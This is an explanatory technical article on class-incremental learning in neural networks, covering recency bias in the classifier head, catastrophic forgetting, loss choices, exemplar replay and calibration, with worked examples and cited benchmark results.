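# Classifier bias toward new tasks in incremental learning, and its correction by replaying feature statistics

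## What does a classifier do when its classes arrive in batches?

In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns disjoint groups of classes one after another and then has to choose among all of them. Each group, together with its training data, is called a task. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives an example in which the first task contains cats and dogs and a later one contains cows and horses. At test time the classifier must tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw both in the same training session. Neural networks do this badly. They tend to assign inputs from old classes to the most recently learned ones, which is known as recency bias. Much of this bias lies in the network's final layer. One correction that takes little computation is to store the mean and covariance of the network's internal representations for each class, then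 retrain the final layer on artificial representations sampled from these statistics.

Tasks arrive in the order $t = 1, \dots, T$. Task $t$ brings a dataset $D_t$ of labelled examples from a set of classes $C_t$, and no class belongs to two tasks. During session $t$, the network trains only on $D_t$. It is then tested on every class seen so far, $C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_t$. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) define the problem this way in their survey of the field, *Class-incremental learning*, and the definition has changed little since.

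The obvious alternative is joint training, which means training on all classes at once. It usually gives the best result, so researchers treat it as the upper bound when they evaluate other methods. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the expense. But joint training requires all the old data, which may no longer be available. Masana and colleagues mention robots with little storage, and health applications where the law forbids keeping patients' data for long.

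### Knowing the task makes it easier

Learning in batches is much less of a problem when the network is given the batch each test image comes from, as in task-incremental learning. It then has to distinguish only between cat and dog, or only between cow and horse. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks this as the easiest kind of continual learning. One could even train a separate network for each task, which would prevent forgetting entirely.

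Van de Ven and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each. A network that simply trained on one task after another finished with an accuracy of 61.43% when it was given each image's task and 7.71% when it was not. Part of that drop comes from choosing among 100 classes instead of ten, since accuracy also fell, from 78.78% to 49.78%, with joint training on all the tasks at once. The rest comes from training in sequence, which lowered accuracy relative to joint training by about 17 percentage points when the task was given and 42 when it was not.

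### From image to probability

The classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an input $x$, here always an image, into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. The head is a single linear layer with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. It gives each class a raw score, the logit, which is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$o_k(x) = w_k \cdot f(x)$$

To compute the dot product, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Many heads also add a constant for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. When a new task arrives, the head gains a weight vector for each new class. The head is tiny compared with the backbone. In ViT-B/16, the backbone behind most recent results in this field, the feature dimension $d$ is 768, so a head for 100 classes has 76,800 weights, while the backbone has about 86 million.

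Training needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Suppose an image gets a logit of 2 for cat, 1 for cow and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

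Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the image above, it is 0.41 if the animal is a cat, 1.41 if it is a cow and 2.41 if it is a horse. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this loss.

### Two versions of the loss

When classes arrive in batches, someone has to decide which of them belong in the softmax's denominator. Masana and colleagues distinguish two options. The full softmax loss includes all $N_t$ classes seen up to task $t$:

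$$L_{\text{full}} = -\log \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} e^{o_j}}$$

The masked softmax loss includes only the classes of the current task:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\log \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{j \in C_t} e^{o_j}}$$

In both, $y$ is the correct class. Take the same three logits, and suppose cat is an old class while cow and horse belong to the current task. For an image of a cow, the full loss is 1.41. The masked loss leaves out the cat logit and uses only the logits for cow and horse, 1 and 0. This gives cow a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.31. Despite this lower loss, the network would still label the cow a cat, because cat has the highest logit.

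Both losses have a drawback. With the full loss, a session on cows and horses also changes the weight vector for cats, although the session contains no cats. The masked loss leaves that vector unchanged, but training then never compares the score for cat with the score for cow. Masana and colleagues tested both losses on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, using a convolutional network that started from random weights and had no access to old data. Accuracy was 27.9% with the full loss and 31.0% with the masked loss after three tasks, and 7.9% and 10.1% after ten. They call the masked version "a much stronger baseline", which is fair relative to the full loss, but 10.1% accuracy is still too low for a usable classifier.

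### Forgetting, and the option of keeping old examples

Such collapses are instances of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network rapidly and drastically loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data did severe damage. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that Hinton and his co-authors had guessed otherwise in 1986, expecting the many small weight changes made for a new task to mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. Limited capacity doesn't explain the forgetting, since the same network can learn both tasks if training alternates between them.

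A learner can store a small number of real training examples from old classes, called exemplars, and mix them with the new data. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) describes two ways to set the memory size. The learner can keep a fixed number of exemplars per class, so the memory grows with every task, or fix the total and divide it among the classes seen so far. With a total of 2,000, each class has 200 exemplars after the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 and only 20 after all hundred. In the experiment by Masana and colleagues, even a memory this small raised the final accuracy of plain training from 7.9% to 37.9%.

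Privacy rules or storage limits sometimes prevent the learner from keeping images as exemplars. Much current research adopts this stricter, exemplar-free setting, including *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) and *Quantum-Gated Task-interaction Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026). The second paper states that the learner neither stores nor replays any samples from earlier stages. A class's mean and covariance are not samples, so a method that stores them still counts as exemplar-free.

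### Starting from a pre-trained network

Masana and colleagues restricted their survey to networks trained from random weights, so that knowledge of classes seen in earlier training could not distort the comparison. Much of the later work instead starts from a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large collection of images. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. A common choice for pre-training is ImageNet-21K, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Pre-training can also be self-supervised, which means it uses no labels.

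Pre-training raises the accuracy that joint training can reach. In *SLCA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues jointly trained a pre-trained ViT-B/16 to 93.22% on CIFAR-100, whereas van de Ven and colleagues obtained 49.78%. The comparison is imperfect because the second network was a much smaller convolutional one and had some pre-training of its own on a related set of photographs. The survey's worry about earlier classes also has some basis. The categories of ImageNet-R, one of the standard tests, overlap with those of ImageNet-21K, so its "new" classes are not entirely new to the backbone. Zhang and colleagues reply that the images themselves are different, since they are either hard cases or pictures in other styles, and that the backbone has to adapt considerably to handle them.

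The simplest way to teach such a network a series of tasks is sequential fine-tuning, which trains the whole network on each task in turn, starting from the weights learned on the previous one, with no measure against forgetting. Researchers usually include it as the worst case. Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier studies made it look worse than it is by using a learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each training step, of 0.005 for the entire network. Their variant, the slow learner, lowers the rate to 0.0001 for the backbone, a fiftieth of the earlier value, and doubles it to 0.01 for the head. On some benchmarks, this change alone adds more than 40 points of accuracy.

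They argue that large steps fit the backbone too closely to each task in turn, until it loses the general-purpose features it learned in pre-training. In *SLCA++*, the extended version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also conjecture that pre-trained weights resist forgetting by themselves, and that large steps had masked this effect. The argument does not apply to training from scratch, because a network with random weights has no general-purpose features to preserve.

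The gap between the backbone and classifier learning rates defines the slow learner, and the best backbone rate depends on how the backbone was pre-trained. The appendix to *SLCA* (2023) tries a range of backbone rates. With supervised pre-training, 0.0001 gives the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks, but with self-supervised pre-training, a rate ten times larger does clearly better on three of them.

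The slow learner uses the masked loss, so each session trains only the backbone and the weight vectors of that session's classes. The backbone changes slowly, so an old cat photograph yields a somewhat different feature vector after each new task. This also happens in some methods that describe their backbone as frozen. *One Adapter, Many Tasks*, for instance, leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged but trains small added modules, called adapters, inside every block of the transformer. Here, "backbone" means everything that turns the input into a feature vector, including the adapters, so the backbone in that method is not frozen.

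### Benchmarks and measures

Four image collections recur throughout this literature. Zhang and colleagues divide each at random into ten tasks.

| Benchmark | Contents | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, in small photographs | 500 per class |
| ImageNet-R | 200 classes, in unusual styles or otherwise hard to recognise | 24,000, or about 120 per class |
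| CUB-200 | 200 classes of birds | about 30 per class |
| Cars-196 | 196 types of car | 8,144, or about 42 per class |

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R are relatively coarse-grained, with most classes looking quite different from one another. CUB-200 and Cars-196 are fine-grained. In CUB-200, for example, a classifier may have to learn to distinguish two kinds of sparrow from thirty photographs of each.

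The main measure is last accuracy, the accuracy over all classes after the final task. Masana and colleagues instead average the accuracies of the separate tasks, which gives the same result when the tasks are equally large. Some papers also report incremental accuracy, the average of the accuracies measured after each task on the classes seen so far. It is usually higher than last accuracy because the early tests include fewer classes to confuse. Both measures count all errors equally, so labelling a cat as a dog, a class from the same task, counts as much as labelling it as a cow, a class from a different task.

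## How do we know the head is biased, and how much of the forgetting does it explain?

Last accuracy shows how often a network is wrong, and a confusion matrix shows which classes it confuses. The matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the share of the row's images that the network assigned to that column. A perfect classifier fills only the diagonal, while recency bias produces a broad band in the columns of the newest classes. Masana and colleagues found this band on CIFAR-100 after plain sequential training. It was much fainter when the network kept 2,000 exemplars.

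Exemplars do not remove the bias, though. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, also with 2,000 exemplars, and it still misclassified many images from the first 80 classes as one of the last 20.

The grid shows which classes the network confuses, but not which part of the network is at fault. The network may label a cat as a cow because the head's weight vector for cows gives excessive scores. Or the backbone may have changed so much that photographs of cats now yield cow-like feature vectors, in which case no head could tell the two apart. Both faults produce errors in the same cell. Masana and colleagues also warn of inter-task confusion, which arises because the network never trains on cats and cows in the same session, so none of its layers learns to separate them. On its own, this should cause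 errors in both directions, cats to cows and cows to cats, so a lopsided grid suggests that something else is wrong too.

### Counting errors in each direction

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured this lopsidedness in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*. They also split CIFAR-100 into five steps of 20 classes. They trained one network with cross-entropy alone and another with cross-entropy plus distillation, a loss that pushes a network to reproduce its predecessor's outputs for the old classes. After the last step, they tested each network on 8,000 images from the 80 old classes and 2,000 from the 20 newest.

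| Errors | Cross-entropy | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Old-class images, out of 8,000 | 5,360 | 5,326 |
| of which assigned to a new class | 4,027 | 4,314 |
| of which assigned to another old class | 1,333 | 1,012 |
| New-class images, out of 2,000 | 314 | 383 |

The first network misclassified 67% of the old-class images but only 16% of the new ones. If its 5,360 errors on old classes had been spread evenly over the 99 wrong answers, about 1,080 would have gone to the newest 20 classes, but nearly four times that many did. Including the new-class images it classified correctly, at least 5,713 of the 10,000 test images received a new-class label, although only 2,000 belonged to those classes.

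The distillation column shows why the direction matters. Confusion among old classes fell by about a quarter, so distillation did preserve some knowledge. But the network also assigned more old images to new classes, which cancelled almost all of this gain. Overall accuracy slipped from 43.3% to 42.9%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the distillation loss compares outputs for old classes only. If cat and dog are old classes and cow is a new one, the loss penalises mistaking a cat for a dog but may barely penalise mistaking a cat for a cow.

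A better head would not rescue all 4,027 images. If all of them became correct and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to 83.5%, but Wu and colleagues reached only 60.93% in the same five-step setting, even when they retrained the head on all the real data. Many of these cat images would be misclassified as dogs if the network could no longer classify them as cows.

### Measuring the weight vectors

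One can also inspect the head directly, without any test images. A logit is an inner product, so it depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

$$o_k(x) = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert f(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

The norm $\lVert w_k \rVert$ of a weight vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At the same acute angle to the feature vector, a longer weight vector gives a higher logit. Zhao and colleagues computed the norms after every step. After the first step, the 20 vectors were roughly equal in length. After each of the four later steps, the vectors for the new classes were much longer than those for the old ones. Their correction, weight aligning, scales the new vectors down to match the old ones.

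However, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a long weight vector does not guarantee a high logit. In many networks, the features are never negative, so large negative weights make the weight vector longer but the logit lower. For example, with the feature vector $(1, 2)$, the weight vector $(3, -4)$ has length 5 and gives a logit of $-5$, while $(1, 1)$ has length 1.41 and gives a logit of 3.

The weight-length explanation is still in use. Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, cite it as the reason for rescaling the head after every task. But it does not hold everywhere. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, looked for the same pattern in text classifiers built on pre-trained language models. Their main example was CLINC150, a collection of short requests classified by what the user wants and split into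 15 tasks. The new classes got much higher logits than the old ones, as usual, but their weight vectors were not longer. With one of the language models, BERT-large, the vectors for newer classes were shorter.

The remaining possible source of bias is the angle between the weight vectors and the features. Zheng and colleagues measured how far each old weight vector had moved relative to the features. When the network had just learned a task, they computed the cosine between each of its weight vectors and the mean feature vector of every class. They repeated this after later tasks and averaged the absolute differences, so a value of zero would mean that the weight vectors had not moved relative to the classes. The old vectors had moved a long way, and they moved even further when the backbone was frozen, so changes in the features cannot explain the movement. Comparing norms would have missed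 this bias, so although unequal norms are evidence of a biased head, equal norms do not rule one out.

### Retraining the head alone

The most informative test is to replace the head. After each step, Wu and colleagues froze the backbone and retrained the head on all the real training images from every class so far, including those the learner had to discard. The learner was a 32-layer convolutional network that used exemplars and distillation. The table gives its percentage accuracy over the classes learned so far.

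| Classes learned | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head trained in sequence | 85.05 | 72.22 | 59.41 | 50.43 | 40.34 |
| Head retrained on all data | 84.39 | 76.15 | 69.51 | 64.03 | 60.93 |

After the first 20 classes, retraining the head makes almost no difference, since it has already been trained on all the data available so far. The gap then widens to 20.59 points. Both rows use the same features, so the backbone already contained the information needed for those extra correct answers.

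Joint training does better still, and what separates it from the retrained head lies in the features. The total loss therefore splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{sequential}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{sequential}})}_{\text{head}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{retrained}})}_{\text{features}}$$

Here, $A$ is last accuracy. Wu and colleagues plot joint training as a curve without printing its final value, so one cannot turn the 20.59 points into an exact share of the forgetting. (They also call both joint training and the retrained head an "upper bound", which has probably confused some readers.)

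The head's share of the forgetting comes from all of its faults, not only recency bias. A head with no bias toward any task could still separate cats from cows poorly. Some evidence suggests that recency bias accounts for most of the head's share in this case. BiC, a correction that only rescales and shifts the new classes' logits, reached 56.69% accuracy, which closes about four fifths of the gap to the retrained head.

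*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the weight vectors of classes absent from the current training session removed much of the bias. This also suggests that the head is a source of the bias, although it doesn't measure how good the features are.

### Pre-trained transformers

Wu and colleagues trained their network from scratch. For pre-trained transformers, the closest equivalent to their experiment is the linear probe, a new linear head trained on frozen features to measure how much information they contain. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the slow learner after every task, using all classes of the benchmark, including those the backbone had not yet been trained on. The probes tended to improve as the backbone learned more tasks, so it was gaining useful knowledge overall. After the last task, the probes' accuracy was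 close to that of joint training and far higher than that of the head trained sequentially.

Their accuracies with supervised pre-training show how much there was to explain:

| Benchmark | Joint training | Slow learner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.22 | 88.86 | 4.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.60 | 71.80 | 7.80 |
| CUB-200 | 88.00 | 68.07 | 19.93 |
| Cars-196 | 80.31 | 49.74 | 30.57 |

Since the probes nearly matched joint training, the head accounts for most of each gap. The gap is widest on the fine-grained bird and car datasets. This may be because, as Wu and colleagues suggested in 2019, the margin between similar-looking classes is thin, so a small bias in the scores pushes many images across the boundary.

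The slow learner's masked loss leaves the old weight vectors unchanged, but its head still classifies poorly. So although freezing those vectors helped a lot in the repetition experiments, it isn't enough to make scores from different sessions comparable.

The head is not always the main cause of forgetting. With the larger, uniform learning rate, sequential fine-tuning reached only 41.77% on CIFAR-100, about 51 points below joint training. Switching to the slow learner's rates recovered 47 of those points without correcting the head afterwards. The head explains most of the loss that remains once the backbone is trained at a lower rate.

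Newer methods for adapting transformers have the same weakness. *STABLE* (2026) tests three of them, L2P, DualPrompt and InfLoRA, with both the linear head from their original code and a nearest-class-mean head. The nearest-class-mean head has no trained weight vectors and assigns an image to the class whose average feature vector is closest. On ImageNet-R in 100 tasks, replacing the linear head with this one raised accuracy from 34.43% to 68.60% for L2P, from 27.44% to 70.39% for DualPrompt and from 38.90% to 72.54% for InfLoRA. On CIFAR-100 in 50 tasks, the gains were smaller, between about 18 and 27 points.

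*STABLE* says the difference between the two benchmarks is consistent with a bias that grows with the number of tasks. That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in their images, so the comparison can't settle it. A nearest-class-mean head also doesn't show the best performance the features could support, as a head retrained on all the data would. Still, gains of more than 33 points on ImageNet-R from changing the head leave little doubt that a linear head trained in sequence fails to use much of the information in these backbones' features.

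### Language models

The gap between good features and a poor head is even larger in text. When Zheng and colleagues trained generative language models on the 15 tasks of CLINC150 in sequence, accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%. But the accuracy of linear probes on the same models barely declined after the second task, so a new linear layer could still classify the requests.

However, a good probe result is easier to get on some problems than others. On CLINC150, even models that started from random weights scored well after sequential training. On relation extraction, the harder task of identifying how two things in a sentence are related, pre-training made a considerable difference. A probe measures what a new head can learn from the features, which may be a lot on an easy problem even if the backbone has retained little from its earlier training.

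Outside classification, the output layer may matter much less. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) studied 14 pairs of language models, most of them a base model and a version trained further on instructions, mathematics or code. The later versions were worse at predicting ordinary web text. Yang tried to undo this by adding a fixed bonus or penalty to the score of each token (a word or part of a word). This recovered less than 10% of the lost performance in every pair. Also dividing all the scores by a fitted constant raised the best result to 36%, but models trained further on mathematics recovered only about 1%.

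This correction is far weaker than retraining an output layer, so the result does not contradict the probes. But it is evidence against a simple preference for certain outputs as the main cause of this kind of forgetting. In Yang's control experiment, random noise in the output weights of a small simulated model caused damage with no deliberate preference for any token, yet the combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss. A correction can therefore work without matching the fault that caused the damage, which is a reason for some caution about the four fifths that BiC recovered.

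### Two meanings of "overconfident"

A head that favours new classes is often called overconfident, but the word has two meanings. It can mean that the logits of new classes are too high relative to those of old classes, which is recency bias and changes the predicted label. It can also mean that the network is poorly calibrated, with probabilities higher than its hit rate, as when it gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time.

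Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025), in *T-CIL*, measure calibration in the standard way, with the expected calibration error. The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the predicted class. One sorts all $N$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_i$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i) \bigr|$$

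Bias toward new classes and overconfidence can each occur without the other. Suppose a test set has 100 cats, an old class, and 100 cows, a new one. The network labels all the cows correctly, assigning each label a probability of 0.70. It labels 70 cats correctly with a probability of 0.60 each, and mislabels the other 30 as cows with a probability of 0.55 each. All 30 errors favour the new class, and subtracting 0.3 from the cow logit would correct them without changing any other answer. But the network isn't overconfident. It is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, and confidence doesn't exceed accuracy in either of the two occupied confidence bins.

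Suppose instead that the network gets 80 cats and 80 cows right, and gives every answer, right or wrong, a probability of 0.99. It favours neither class, but it is badly overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all logits by 3.3, which lowers the 0.99 to 0.80 and so matches the network's accuracy. It doesn't change any predicted label, so it cannot reduce recency bias.

Both faults are common in practice. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, replaying 2,000 exemplars. The gap in accuracy between new and old tasks grew from 38 points at the fifth task to 60 at the tenth. Averaged over the sequence, accuracy was 56.51% and calibration error was 27.66%. Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, obtained almost the same figures. They also found that confidence exceeded accuracy by more on earlier tasks than on the newest one, as one would expect if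 the network confidently assigns the newest task's labels to old images. After sequential training, overconfidence increased with the gap between the top two logits, but it did not in a network trained jointly on all classes.

Pre-training reduces the problem. With a ViT-B/16 and 2,000 exemplars, Yun and colleagues measured a calibration error of 6.23% on CIFAR-100 and 10.68% on ImageNet-R.

Methods that raise accuracy or correct the bias toward new tasks do not reliably reduce calibration error. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Hwang and colleagues found that DER, which adds new parts to the network for each task, raised accuracy from 31.95% with plain replay to 46.62%, but also raised calibration error from 32.56% to 39.00%. Weight aligning did better on both measures on CIFAR-100, with an accuracy of 64.34% and a calibration error of 8.89%. BiC is designed to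 correct the balance between old and new logits, but when Yun and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, its calibration error was still 34.19% after temperature scaling.

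## Why does training in sequence favour the newest classes?

Training with cross-entropy lowers the scores of classes that are missing from the data, and in sequential training those are the old classes. This follows from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the full softmax loss can be written as

$$L = -o_y + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

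The slope with respect to the logit $o_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. Since $o_k = w_k \cdot f(x)$, the chain rule multiplies this slope by the feature vector:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \bigl(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\bigr)\, f(x)$$

Here, $\mathbb{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times the learning rate $\eta$, from $w_k$. Each step therefore pulls the correct class's weight vector toward the image's features and pushes all the others away.

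If the image with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for cow and 0 for horse shows a horse, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The step pushes the cat vector away with a strength of 0.665 and the cow vector with 0.245, and pulls the horse vector closer with 0.910, the sum of the two pushes. Cow and horse both belong to the current task, so photographs of cows will pull the cow vector back. The session contains no photographs of cats, so the push on the cat vector never reverses, although it weakens as the cat's probability falls.

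The step also shifts an old cat photograph $x'$ toward the horse class if its features point partly in the same direction as the horse's. With the backbone held fixed, the step lowers the photograph's cat logit by $0.665\,\eta\, f(x) \cdot f(x')$ and raises its horse logit by $0.910\,\eta\, f(x) \cdot f(x')$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an inner product of 1, the cat logit's lead over the horse logit shrinks by about 0.16, and a session has thousands of such steps.

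*New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the last operation in many convolutional networks replaces negative feature values with zero. The inner product of two such feature vectors cannot be negative, so pushing an old class's weights away from a new image's features can never raise that class's logit for any image. In vision transformers, features can be negative, so the harm depends on how similar the images' features are.

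Liang and colleagues also measured the effect in online learning, where the network trains on each new image only once. With 5,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, both the average head weight and the average logit were higher for new classes than for old ones, and the gap grew as tasks accumulated. The bias can therefore appear without many passes over the new data.

### Exemplars leave the classes unequal

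Exemplars provide some pull on the old classes' weight vectors. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks and 2,000 exemplars are kept, the last session trains on 5,000 new images and 2,000 old ones. That is 500 images for each new class but only about 22 for each of the 90 old classes. One pass over the data pulls a new class's vector toward its own features 500 times and pushes it away from other classes' features 6,500 times. The same pass pulls an old class's vector about 22 times and pushes it about 6,978 times.

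*DLER* (2026) describes this as unbalanced competition, which worsens as more old classes share a fixed memory. It notes that the process also occurs in heads that use the cosine of the angle instead of the inner product, so making all weight vectors equally long does not remove the cause.

The size of the resulting bias can be estimated from the class frequencies in the training data. If the head has an added constant for each class, the gradient for that constant is $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$. Training settles when this gradient averages zero, which happens when the mean predicted probability of each class equals its share of the training data. Because a new class is 22.5 times as common as an old one, a network that estimates probabilities well would raise the new class's logit by $\log 22.5 \approx 3.1$ relative to the old one's. That advantage is unwarranted on a test set with equal numbers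 of each class. The figure is only a rough guide, since a large network can memorise its training images, and its test logits may then follow the class frequencies less closely.

The number of exemplars matters in practice. Masana and colleagues compared a fixed memory of 2,000 exemplars with a memory that grew by 20 per class. In the third session, the fixed memory held 100 exemplars per old class, and accuracy was 61.7%, against 46.0% with the growing memory. By the tenth session, the fixed memory held only about 22 per class, and its lead had shrunk to 3.3 points (37.9% against 34.6%). Some of the early lead probably came from better features, since exemplars train the backbone as well as the head.

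There are two problems with correcting the bias by showing the network its exemplars more often. First, a few images may not represent their class well. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) writes the gradient from a class's exemplars as the gradient from all its original data plus a "bias vector". Repeating the same exemplars doesn't reduce this error. Second, the pull from an image is proportional to $1 - p_y$, so it almost disappears once the network has memorised the image.

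The second problem may explain a result in *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020), which split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into ten tasks and kept 10,000 exemplars. In the ordinary mixture of old and new data, exemplars made up about one image in 14 during each later session. Raising this proportion to one in five alone made accuracy considerably worse, and the predictions were still highly biased toward new classes.

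### The order of the classes also matters

In *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, Ma and Zhu (2026) found that, among old classes with the same number of exemplars, those learned earlier had lower recall in several methods, meaning that the network recognised fewer of their images. These classes also had higher precision, so when the network did predict one of them, it was more often right. Unequal numbers of training images cannot be the only cause of this pattern, because old classes with the same number of exemplars should then suffer equally.

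They explain it with a running score $Q_k$ for each class. After each training image, the score changes as follows:

$$Q_k \leftarrow \lambda (Q_k + a_k)$$

Here, $a_k$ is $+1$ if the image belongs to class $k$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that makes older images count less. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the network sees two cats followed by two cows. The score for cats goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, $-0.125$ and then $-0.5625$, while the score for cows ends at $+0.5625$. Both classes had two images, but the most recent steps pushed the cat vector away. Ma and Zhu prove that if two classes have the same number of images, the class whose images come earlier never ends with the higher score. The theorem applies to this score, which assumes that the influence of old images fades. Ma and Zhu acknowledge that a fixed exponential rate is a simplification.

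Their remedy is to weaken the push on classes with low scores. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with 2,000 exemplars, this raised last accuracy from 42.39% to 47.64% at the best setting they tried. The strongest weighting lowered it below 39%. The remedy also raised iCaRL's accuracy from 45.39% to 47.36% with 20 exemplars per class. iCaRL predicts with a nearest-class-mean head instead of the linear one, so training order must affect the backbone too.

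### The masked loss gives tasks no common scale

The masked loss removes the push on old classes entirely. Its gradient has the same form, but it covers only the classes in $C_t$ and is zero for all others. The problem here is a missing comparison. Suppose that one adds the same vector $v$ to every weight vector of the current task. Every logit in the task changes by $v \cdot f(x)$, which cancels:

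$$\frac{e^{o_y + v \cdot f(x)}}{\sum_{j \in C_t} e^{o_j + v \cdot f(x)}} = \frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_{j \in C_t} e^{o_j}}$$

For example, raising the logits for cow and horse from 1 and 0 to 6 and 5 leaves the probability of cow at 0.731 when only these two classes are compared. But the old class, cat, has a logit of 2, which is the highest of the three before the change and the lowest after it. Training does not favour either set of logits, so the offset between tasks is undetermined. In ViT-B/16, $v$ has 768 entries, so 768 numbers per task are undetermined. Masana and colleagues name this lack of comparability between tasks' outputs as a cause of recency bias.

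An undetermined offset could favour old tasks just as well as new ones, though. Plain gradient descent does not even move it in either direction. The probabilities within a task add up to 1, so the gradients of its weight vectors cancel:

$$\sum_{k \in C_t} \frac{\partial L_{\text{masked}}}{\partial w_k} = \Bigl(\sum_{k \in C_t} p_k - 1\Bigr) f(x) = 0$$

The sum of the task's weight vectors therefore stays constant throughout training. If all the vectors start near zero, the average logit of every task stays near zero for any image. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, does not change this, but it can change under Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately.

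The network probably favours recent tasks because their logits are more spread out. It predicts the class with the highest logit, and a task can have a high maximum even if its average is zero. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 3 for cat and $-3$ for dog from the old weight vectors, and 1 for cow and $-1$ for horse from the new ones. The network correctly predicts cat. The backbone then changes while the cat vector stays the same, so the photograph's features no longer match that vector as well. If the logits for cat and dog shrink to 0.8 and $-0.8$, the network predicts cow, even though both tasks still have an average of zero. The newest weight vectors are less affected because they were trained together with the current backbone.

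Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can reduce the old classes' logits further. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay factor of 0.0001, a weight vector that gets no other updates shrinks by about a third in 40,000 steps. Masana and colleagues mention this shrinkage as a reason to freeze the old classes' weight vectors completely.

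The constant sum follows from the algebra, but the explanation based on spread is an inference. Zhang and colleagues gained more than 40 points on some benchmarks by training the backbone more slowly, which fits this explanation because a slower backbone stays closer to the old weight vectors. But slower training also protects the features themselves, and the gain doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

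### Freezing the old weights

Masana and colleagues measured 7.9% accuracy with the full loss. A network would get the same score by classifying 79% of the last task's images correctly and every other image incorrectly, so a network trained with the full loss retains almost nothing of the older tasks.

With the backbone frozen after the first task, the full loss gave 5.3% and the masked loss 14.4%. Both networks had the same fixed features, so the difference comes entirely from the loss used to train the head. Masking gained 9.1 points here, compared with 2.2 when the backbone kept changing, as expected if old weight vectors are useful only while they match the features.

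Training the frozen network's head with the full loss and 2,000 exemplars gave 37.1% after three tasks, compared with 31.3% for the masked loss without exemplars. After ten tasks, the full loss with exemplars gave only 11.3%, compared with 14.4% for the masked loss. Each old class had few exemplars left by then, and the harm from having fewer images of old classes than of new ones may have outweighed the benefit of seeing old images.

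*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* reports a larger effect from freezing. Its network first learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100, then trained in 99 short sessions, in which each of the 100 classes had a 15% chance of appearing. With the full loss, accuracy collapsed, and the network forgot more of a class the longer ago it had last appeared. Elastic weight consolidation and memory aware synapses, which protect the backbone by penalising changes to important weights, did not prevent this, because every step still pushed the weight vectors of absent classes away from the current features. Once those vectors were frozen, the two methods averaged 47.7% and 49.3% accuracy over the sequence, compared with 69.8% for joint training.

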